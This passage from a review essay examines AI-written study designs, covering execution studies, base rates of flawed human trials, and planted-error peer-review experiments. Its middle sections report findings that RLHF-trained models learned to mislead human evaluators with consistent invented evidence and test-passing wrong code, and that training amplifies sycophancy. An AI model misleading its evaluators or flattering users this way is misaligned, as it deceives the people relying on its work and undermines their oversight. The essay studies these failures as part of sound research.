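| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas also dropped significantly more on the other three measures. They scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower afterwards, though with only 43 projects the final differences were not significant.

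Si and colleagues call the fall the ideation–execution gap. Part of it has nothing to do with design. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether it had worked, so a method that did not help could lose points for effectiveness and excitement even if the experiment was sound. The executed AI ideas may also have scored a little high at first by chance. They averaged 5.38 overall before execution, compared with 4.83 and 5.32 for the two sets of AI ideas in the first study.

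The second group of reviewers also criticised the experiments, which the first group had rarely discussed in detail. They said that one project did not use the same metrics as earlier work, so nobody could compare its results with existing methods. Another tested its method only against the simplest alternatives, although well-known stronger ones existed. Reviewers also found methods that took too much computing time or were unlikely to work elsewhere. Most of these weaknesses were visible in the written plans, or a reader could at least have asked about them. They are the closest thing in these studies to hidden flaws in a model's designs, and they support the weak form of premise 2, that some designs have hidden flaws.

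The researchers who carried out the ideas may have removed other flaws before reviewers saw them. They had to keep the proposed method but could change details of the experiment, such as datasets, metrics and rival methods, and they made about three changes per idea. They changed metrics about twice as often per idea for the AI ideas (13 changes to 24 ideas) as for the human ones (5 changes to 19 ideas). Some changes added a metric rather than correcting a mistake, and others may have made the design worse. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by people with an automatic one to save time and money, and a reviewer of one of these projects complained that it was hard to tell whether the method had worked. Leaving out all six did not change the main result.

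The second group of reviewers also scored soundness, giving the human projects an average of 5.38 and the AI projects 4.73 (p = 0.01). But that p-value assumes that all 181 reviews are independent. Four or five reviewers judged each project, and reviews of the same project probably resemble one another. If the reviews were independent, the difference of 0.65 would be about 2.5 standard errors. With an average of 4.2 reviews per project, the design-effect formula shows that a correlation of about 0.18 between reviews of the same project would reduce this to 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Reviewers of finished papers could easily agree that much, so the gap is only weak evidence that the model's ideas led to less sound studies. The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores doesn't have this problem, because the researchers averaged each project's reviews before comparing.

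### Agents that carry out their own designs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model much more recent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, as an agent that could run code, search the web and launch experiments on its own. They took the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One asked how the "personas" of language models are structured and how to control them. The other asked how to detect a change in the character of the data that a model for tables receives. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other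 a 1, both of which mean rejection.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their designs were poor. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors', and dropped them after tests on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic. These tests had too little power to show that a hypothesis was wrong. In the second project, the agent tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that they didn't help and concluded that no internal signal would. The original author called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The reviewer of the personas paper objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and that one of its measures was weak and potentially circular.

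Lack of time or money doesn't explain these choices. The personas agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three approaches, but it settled on one after five hours and used just over a third of its budget for the model. Late in the project, it ran a fairer comparison that gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But the study covered only two research questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. They graded finished papers, so it is hard to tell how they would have rated the plans alone.

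The result is some evidence against premise 1, because these experts found the designs implausible. But they had spent months on the same problems. A reviewer with only an hour and no special knowledge of the question might have been more lenient, as one of the automatic reviewing tools was when it recommended accepting early drafts.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the distribution of models' ideas with that of ideas in human-written papers. How closely the two distributions match doesn't show how well a model plans each experiment.

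None of these studies measured how often the designs had hidden flaws. Jin and colleagues measured resemblance, Hauptman and colleagues checked facts and completeness, and Si and colleagues averaged scores across projects without deciding which designs had failed.

### How often human designs are flawed

People often design bad studies too, so even a high rate of flaws in models' designs would not show that models are worse than people. *Tolerating bad health research* (Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues, 2022) examined the trials in 96 randomly selected Cochrane reviews, in which reviewers gather the trials on a medical question and judge how far each can be trusted. Of the 1,640 trials with a rating, the reviewers had judged 62% to be at high risk of bias, 30% at unclear risk and 8% at low risk. More than half of all participants were in trials at high risk.

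Pirosca and colleagues call the high-risk trials "bad", but the 62% is not the share of unsound designs. A trial counts as high-risk if it does badly in any one area, such as randomisation method, missing data or blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Patients in a trial comparing surgery with physiotherapy will always know which they received. Other problems arise only after the design stage, for example when researchers leave out results they dislike. The ratings also miss some faults, so a trial with far too few participants can still be rated as having a low risk of bias.

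The share of trials with faults that their designers could easily have avoided is a more useful comparison. Pirosca and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate by Yordanov and colleagues that easy changes to the design would have brought important improvements in 42% of trials with a risk of bias (95% confidence interval 36% to 49%). In 142 trials at high risk of bias, the most common problem was excluding some patients from the analysis, which happened in 50 trials. Another 22 handled missing data poorly. Both faults are easy to prevent at the design stage, whereas the lack of blinding in many of the other trials was harder to fix. If the 42% estimate also held for the 62% of trials at high risk in the Cochrane reviews, about 26% of all trials would have had an important fault that was easy to avoid, though this figure is rough because it combines two different samples.

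Studies of single fields give higher numbers because they count more things as flaws. *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials* found avoidable design flaws in 36 of 74 published trials of weight-loss surgery (48.6%). *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* found that about half of immunotherapy trials had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one area. Both include unclear risk, so a trial could count as flawed merely because its authors did not explain how they had randomised patients. By that standard, however, 92% of the trials in the Cochrane reviews would be flawed. The human base rate evidently depends heavily on which trials the assessors choose and how strictly they judge them.

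Because these faults are so common, registered trials are also a weaker standard for judging a model's designs. But Jin and colleagues took half of their trials from leading journals, which probably publish better trials than average.

None of the medical studies of model-written designs used the risk-of-bias ratings behind the 62% and 26% figures, so we can't compare models with those figures. The only reasonably large direct comparison here is the NLP study, in which human and AI ideas went through the same process. Both sets of ideas scored lower overall after researchers carried them out, and the AI ideas' scores fell about three times as much.

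## Why a flawed draft convinces its readers

In the NLP study, reviewers preferred the model's ideas to the human ones until researchers carried the ideas out. This is probably partly because of how developers train language models and partly because of how people judge text they can't fully check. Much of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, so it may not fully apply to study designs.

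### Learning the form of a methods section

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which includes many published papers. Methods sections are easy to learn this way because they are so regular. Those for trials routinely give the difference to be detected, a significance level of 5%, a power of 80% or 90%, and the number of patients required. A model that has processed thousands of such passages can easily write another. But most of them come from trials that randomised individual patients. If a user asks for a trial that randomises clinics, the usual passage will still read well, but the sample size will be wrong.

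Similarly, Markey and colleagues found that before GPT-4 could search for official guidance, it got a protocol's terminology right but often departed from regulators' recommendations.

Published papers also understate how often research fails. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a survey of over 4,600 papers in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports, whose publication doesn't depend on the result. Lee argues that language models inherit a picture of science in which most experiments succeed.

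A negative result does not mean that the design failed, however. The RECOVERY trial of hydroxychloroquine had a negative result and a sound design. To learn to avoid hidden flaws, a model would need examples of unsound designs with explanations of what was wrong. Some exist, such as the commentaries on trials with one cluster per group, but many flawed designs stay in the literature without a warning. Lee cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims (about 73% of all the articles) relied on weak baselines, meaning rival methods that were too easy to beat. A model that learned to plan comparisons from these articles would usually learn to plan unfair ones.

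This explanation is still a hypothesis. Lee proposes having models estimate how likely completed clinical trials were to succeed, based on what was known at the start, to see whether the models are too optimistic. But this experiment would test how well they forecast results, and a model could be too optimistic about results and still plan sound studies.

There is some direct evidence that models overlook flaws in study designs, though it doesn't show why. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have models do research on their own. In one, the hypothesis was too simple to support any conclusion, and the models missed this even when they reflected on their work. Another had basic logical errors in its experimental design. The models also wrongly recommended an approach as feasible in six hours on a single graphics processor.

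A study from a German hospital suggests that imitating the form of an expert's text can even make the content worse. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had models write plain-language documents for cancer patients, not study designs. Each document explained the conclusions of a tumour board, a group of specialists who recommend treatment based on a tumour's genetic features. The models received either instructions alone or instructions plus an expert-written example for each variable part of the document, to show them the right tone and level of detail.

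Documents written with the examples scored higher on automatic measures of quality. For the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, the median score for word overlap with expert-written documents rose from 0.53 to 0.67. But when seven oncologists checked 25 pairs of documents from this model, they found critical errors, which could harm the patient, in 10 of the documents written with the examples and 5 of those written without. This was mainly because the model had copied content from the examples as well as style. It recommended a drug from the example to a patient who should not have had it, and it cited the example's clinical trials instead of the evidence for the patient's own treatment.

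The differences between the two conditions were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. Even if the examples had introduced critical errors into five documents and removed them from none, an exact sign test, which counts how many pairs changed in each direction, would give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. The copied drugs are still errors. Giving a model an earlier protocol as a template might carry a similar risk, for instance if the model copied the earlier trial's intracluster correlation, but Pakull and colleagues did not test this.

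### Training on approval

Developers then usually train the model further on human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If the raters overlook some kind of error, answers with that error will score as well as correct ones. If invented statistics impress the raters, the training will favour them.

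In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The 35 evaluators for the first task were experienced readers, and the ten for the second were students who knew the programming language. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

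The false approval rate here is the share of wrong answers that evaluators called correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in evaluators' overall approval | False approval rate before RLHF | False approval rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
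| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often than before. The evaluators spent as much time on the answers as before and slightly more on the programs, so they hadn't become careless.

After RLHF, the models still made errors, but the errors were harder to see. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the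 cause.

These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward imitated human judgement by checking whether a program passed two simple tests. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction. But on one of the benchmarks, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

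Neither study tested study designs, but there is reason to expect the same problem with them. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that software has to run and pass tests, while in much of empirical science only experiments can settle whether a claim is right. Someone rating a draft protocol has no experimental results to go by, so they can reward only what looks sound. But an expert who spends a day on a protocol in their own field may be much harder to mislead than someone given three minutes with an unfamiliar passage.

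### When the request contains the flaw

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Suppose an official asks for a protocol to compare a new health programme in one town with usual care in another, with 200 people in each. This two-town design has the same flaw as the Thai trial. A good answer would point this out before offering a design, but a sycophantic one would simply supply the full protocol, with eligibility criteria, outcomes and a plan for missing data. Colleagues who later read it might assume that someone had considered the choice of two towns, when the model had just accepted it.

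Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how training on approval can strengthen this tendency. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward r:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false premise in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%, and that raters prefer agreement, so agreeing answers earn one more point. With β = 1, the weight of the agreeing answers rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82, while the weight of the corrections stays at 0.7. After training, the model agrees in 0.82/(0.82 + 0.7), or about 54%, of its answers. With β = 2, it agrees in about 76%.

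If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise this to just 2.7%. More generally, Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. This protection is probably weakest for hidden flaws, because a model is less likely to be sure that a subtle choice is wrong. In their experiments, the team often found reward models that favoured agreement, and the difference in reward changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tried. They also propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

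*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports others' findings that human raters in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become excessively flattering. None of this concerns study designs. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) is more relevant, warning that a researcher's stated expectations, or a request for supportive evidence, could influence how an AI agent analyses data. But it infers this from studies of other tasks, and analysing data is a different task from designing a study.

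### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

A model can also state a doubtful choice with complete confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, by Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024), asked models to rate their confidence in their answers and found that they tended to be overconfident. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people express confidence. More capable models did better but were still far from reliable. The study used questions with known answers, and the models it tested are now old.

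The studies of model-written protocols in the last section did not compare how confident a model was with how sound its designs were. The nearest thing to evidence is that Kirgis and colleagues' agent drew a sweeping conclusion from a few tests.

Protocols may make the problem worse because people usually write them in a decisive tone. "We assume an intracluster correlation of 0.01" reads the same whether the figure comes from five similar trials or has no source. Misplaced confidence can also spread to the reader. After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators in the question-answering task were completely confident in more of the wrong answers.

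### What polished prose used to tell a reader

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they rely partly on signs of care. Writing a precise, well-organised text used to take effort and some knowledge of the subject, so good prose was evidence, though weak, of good research. A language model can produce such a text in seconds, whatever the quality of the research behind it.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They used word frequencies in the abstracts to identify papers that authors had probably written with AI help. To measure the complexity of the writing, they reversed the Flesch Reading Ease score:

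reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

They measured quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without detected AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The team found the same reversal in referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

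A reader who doesn't know which papers had AI help sees both kinds mixed together, so the complexity of the prose is a weaker guide to quality than before. Kusumegi and colleagues also conclude that complex AI-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Their data don't support the word "disguises", because they measured quality by reviewers' verdicts, and reviewers liked these papers less. If the complex prose had fooled the reviewers, the papers would have been published and counted as good.

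The paper also reports that researchers who adopt language models post many more preprints. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) object that the team dated adoption from the first month in which the detector flagged one of an author's abstracts. Authors are more likely to have an abstract flagged in a month when they post many papers, and by definition they had none flagged in earlier months, so output can appear to rise at adoption even if AI has no effect. When Renault and colleagues instead flagged abstracts that contained ordinary words such as "data" or "paper", they estimated an effect of 0.37, compared with 0.36 when they used an AI detector. Science published the original paper even though its design could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of the dating rule. The objection does not affect the result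 on writing complexity, which does not depend on when authors adopted AI.

The editors of Organization Science, a management journal, had access to papers that never reached publication. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, using a commercial AI detector on the abstracts. Those that arrived after the release of ChatGPT fared as follows:

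| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The more AI writing the detector found, the harder the abstracts were to read. Gartenberg and colleagues measured this with the same Flesch score that Kusumegi and colleagues used in the preprint study, but they treated difficult text as bad writing rather than as a traditional sign of merit. AI-heavy abstracts also contained more jargon, fewer hedges and more specific details such as numbers. Fewer hedges and more specific details could make a protocol look more expert.

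These results count against the simple claim that AI prose fools reviewers. The editors rejected most of the AI-heavy papers, probably without knowing that a model had written them, and most of those papers didn't reach the reviewers. The prose was also not always polished, at least by the editors' measure of readability.

But the editors may have been reacting to the kind of authors who rely heavily on AI. When they compared papers by the same authors, AI use no longer made a significant difference to the decisions. Incentives may also matter, since heavy AI use grew more at business schools whose publication habits had changed markedly in response to a journal ranking. In *Think differently*, Thiel (2026) replies to the editors that AI is not the root of every problem in academia and could help remove long-standing barriers.

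A high rejection rate is weak evidence about hidden flaws, because an editor can reject a paper for an unsuitable topic or thin theory without noticing that the analysis is wrong. Of the 473 papers with the highest AI scores, 15 were invited to revise. A paper whose flaw fooled everyone would be among those 15, or among the lower-scoring papers that also went through. The editors did not check the accepted designs for errors. Planted-error experiments are a better way to measure how often reviewers are fooled.

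### Fluency and automated advice

Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge a statement true if the colour made it easy to read, although the colour had no bearing on whether it was true.

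In *Consequences of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) found that replacing simple words in essays with longer ones made readers think the authors less intelligent. Together, these experiments suggest that fluency helps a clear AI draft but not an overloaded one, which fits the management journal's experience. A draft with a hidden flaw should therefore be most convincing when it is easy to read. Neither experiment tested experts judging a protocol, though, and someone who knows the subject should depend less on how easy the text is to read.

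People can also rely too much on advice because it comes from a machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. The first mistake is especially relevant to a draft protocol, because if the draft never mentions that patients of the same clinic resemble one another, the reader may not think of it.

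Expertise only partly protects readers from being misled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggested ratings of breast X-rays that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but fewer than half when it was wrong. The least experienced rated only about a fifth correctly when it was wrong. Judging a research plan is very different from judging an image, because the reader has more time and can ask the author questions. But a busy researcher who asked for the draft to save time may be in a similar position to the radiologists.

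### What developers ask of a model

Developers have published guidelines that address several of these problems. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says its models should express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does, and should not change the facts to please the user. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says they should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also says they should be honest about what they did and did not do, and point out when a plan seems mistaken while leaving the decision to the user. These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and training on approval may encourage the opposite behavior.

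If the draft of the clinic trial had followed these guidelines, it would state the correlation it assumes within clinics, whether that figure came from a similar trial or was a guess, and how the power changes if the correlation is higher or lower. If the user had insisted on 20 clinics, the draft would say that this is probably too few to detect the improvement they hope for. It would also list what the model had not checked, such as whether anyone had recorded the share of patients with controlled blood pressure at these clinics.

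Uncertainty is useful to a reader only if it is this specific. Many papers contain a sentence such as "the results may not apply to other settings", and a model can learn to include it as a convention. Even a model that follows the guidelines honestly will leave the correlation between patients out of its assumptions if it has overlooked it, and the list may still look complete.

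## How many planted errors human and AI reviewers find

Researchers who run a planted-error experiment know what is wrong with the paper, so unlike a journal editor handling real submissions, they can measure what reviewers miss. But the result depends heavily on which faults they plant and doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

### Human reviewers

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal an invented paper describing a trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, relieved migraine. The paper contained ten major and thirteen minor errors. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted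 eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had accepted. Reviewers commented on an average of two. They did about equally well whether or not they knew the authors' names or had to sign their reports.

The BMJ later ran a larger experiment, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). It recruited 607 reviewers and sent them the same three papers one after another, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). They noticed biased randomisation most often and were especially likely to miss errors concerning the study's context.

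Between the first and second papers, one group had a day of in-person training, another received a self-taught package, and a control group had neither. On the second paper, the two trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months after the training, there was no longer clear evidence of a benefit. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

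A reviewer can miss most of the errors and still reject the paper. In the control group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although the group had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors. One serious error is reason enough to reject a paper, and this one had nine. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each error, the chance of finding at least one is about 96% (1 − 0.7⁹). If the paper had only one major error, like a protocol with a single hidden flaw, the chance would be 30%. Three such reviewers would all miss it about 34% of the time (0.7³), and probably more often in practice, because reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of error.

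The reviewers also differed more than chance would explain. If each had the same 29% chance of finding each major error in the first paper, the number they found would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4, but *Keep calm and carry on* reports 1.9. About 5% of them would have found nothing, but *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites earlier findings that 16% of reviewers detected none of nine such errors and 25% detected only one. An average of 30% is therefore a poor guide to how many errors the reviewer of a particular study will find.

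### Language models on the same manuscripts

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted *Large Language Models Detect Methodological Errors That Human Peer Review Misses in Clinical Trials*, a preprint in which 15 models reviewed the BMJ manuscripts. According to Geekweek, a Polish technology site, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. None of the models was specially trained to judge medical papers, and their average times per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes. The human reviewers' 27% is slightly below the 29% to 33% for major errors, possibly because it also counts minor ones.

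The models might have seen the old manuscripts, or discussions of their errors, during training. The team therefore planted the same 14 kinds of error in 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best score was 99%, so memory probably doesn't explain the high scores.

However, the second test shows only that models can find these 14 kinds of error in new papers. Geekweek notes that clinical trials follow strict methodological conventions, so departures are easier for a model to find. The models also had today's guidance on trials, some of which was not yet in common use in 2008.

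Two more models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged whether each review had found each error. They worked blind and with a fixed answer key (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). The key makes this much easier than judging a paper, because the judge only has to match a comment to a known error. But both judges come from Anthropic, as does the top-scoring model, and a generous judge might count a vague remark about "possible selection bias" as finding a specific fault in the randomisation. If people marked a sample of the same reviews, we would know how often this happens.

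### Stopping at the first fatal flaw

Geekweek reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers the comparison a little unfair because a language model keeps checking for errors. Nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error, so a reviewer who found a fatal flaw early could recommend rejection without listing the others. Rust's team acknowledges that this may have lowered the human score.

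The older experiments allow a partial check on whether human scores were low mainly because reviewers stopped after finding a fatal flaw. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had presumably not found one, so they did not have this reason to stop. If early stopping were the main reason, they should have found more errors than reviewers who recommended rejection, but they found fewer. In the BMJ experiment, over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of those who did not. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who would have accepted the paper found 17%.

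These figures don't show how many errors the rejecting reviewers saw but left out. Less careful reviewers are probably overrepresented among those who didn't reject, so their scores understate how many errors people could find if they tried to find them all. A fairer experiment would ask both people and models for a complete list. But stopping early can't explain why a reviewer who was willing to see a paper published after revision found less than a third of its major errors.

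It also does little harm when the question is whether a study should go ahead. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw and rejects the design has prevented a useless study, even if eight other errors go unmentioned. A researcher who wants to repair the design does need the whole list, but for the decision to go ahead, the false approval rate is more informative than the share of errors found. That rate was 24% in the control group for the second BMJ paper, if we count every recommendation other than rejection as approval. The 96% and 27% are shares of errors found, so they don't show whether the models would have approved fewer of these papers than people did.

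### Why other experiments give lower figures

Models do much worse in some other planted-error experiments. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao, Shah and colleagues (2025) took machine learning papers and used language models to insert errors that undermined a key claim. Each reviewing model could then name ten passages where the error might be. The best one, GPT-5, included the right passage 39.1% of the time. Dycke and Gurevych altered papers to break their research logic and found no significant effect on the reviews that automatic reviewers wrote. Both studies date from 2025, so their models are at least about a year older than Opus 5.5.

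Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports even lower scores, but for two models that were already old. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, released in late 2024 and early 2025, found 12.1% of 145 errors in papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

The age of the models is only part of the explanation. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites an experiment by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4, released in 2023, found 7 of 13 planted errors. That is a higher share than GPT-5 found in *FLAWS*, but Liu and Shah used short papers and few errors.

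Three experiments tested models from 2026 on full papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The table gives each experiment's best result, except for Alharbi's, where it gives the combined result of both models.

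| Experiment | Papers | Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah | Short papers | GPT-4 | 54% |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5 | 39.1%, with ten guesses |
| Alharbi | Machine learning | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B | 12.1% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | GPT-5.5 in a reviewing system | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | A system of several models | 70.6% |
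| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |
| Rust's team | Clinical trials, 2008 and 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% and 99% |

The instructions a model receives can matter as much as the model. When Alharbi added one sentence telling the models to verify what they read, the share of errors they found rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the ability to run code and look up papers, and asked it to review the astrophysics papers. It found 28.8% of the errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions on what to check. With the short request, it read the paper and replied without using its tools, whereas with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations. A low score may therefore mean only that a model did not check thoroughly, which is also Shah's objection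 about people.

The number of errors a model finds also depends on how the reviewing system presents the paper. OpenAIReview, the system that did best in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, gives a model one passage at a time with a running summary of everything before it, so the model can compare a passage with a definition several sections earlier. GPT-5.5 found 67.0% of the errors in experimental design and analysis when it read the paper in one go, and 85.2% with OpenAIReview. For small changes to formulas, which a reader can often catch within a single equation, it found 45.8% in one go and 47.3% with OpenAIReview. Comparing passages should help in cases like the clinic trial, whose sample size did not match its randomisation.

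The 85.2% is encouraging for anyone who wants to use models to check designs, but one language model wrote these errors and another selected them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may plant errors that other models easily detect, so the scores could overstate how well models find the flaws that matter most to experts. The team also checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

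The models found Litvak's first set of errors too easily, so he made the errors harder, partly by deleting text. In one paper, he deleted the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In another, he deleted the details of the preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the study) and a statement that the researchers had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader should ask whether the researchers had tried many analyses and kept the best one, but no system flagged this. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

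Litvak's models missed partly different errors, so combining them helped a lot. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, six models together found 83.3% of the errors, about 12 points more than the best one alone. But when Litvak ran the same model three times, it found no additional errors, so repeating a review with the same model may add very little.

Errors that people make by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, collected 91 errors in 83 published papers, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model tested found more than about 21% of them. Those models are now out of date, so the result doesn't show how Opus 5.5 would do. The collection is also skewed toward hard errors, because the journals' reviewers had already missed them. That makes it a demanding test but also a relevant one, since a hidden flaw is one that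 competent readers overlook.

### False alarms

A reviewer that finds many planted errors can also raise many other objections. In Litvak's experiment, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. The systems that found more errors generally made more comments. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, though some probably were, because the original papers had faults of their own.

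Rust's team did test unaltered trials, and Geekweek reports that the models raised objections in 14% to 29% of cases, most often that the results did not sufficiently support the conclusions. Some of these objections may be justified, even though the trials had appeared in journals such as JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine. The seriousness of the rate depends on what counts as a case. If a case is a whole trial, a large majority of the unaltered trials drew no objection. If it is one of the 14 kinds of error in one trial, an unaltered trial would draw two to four objections on average.

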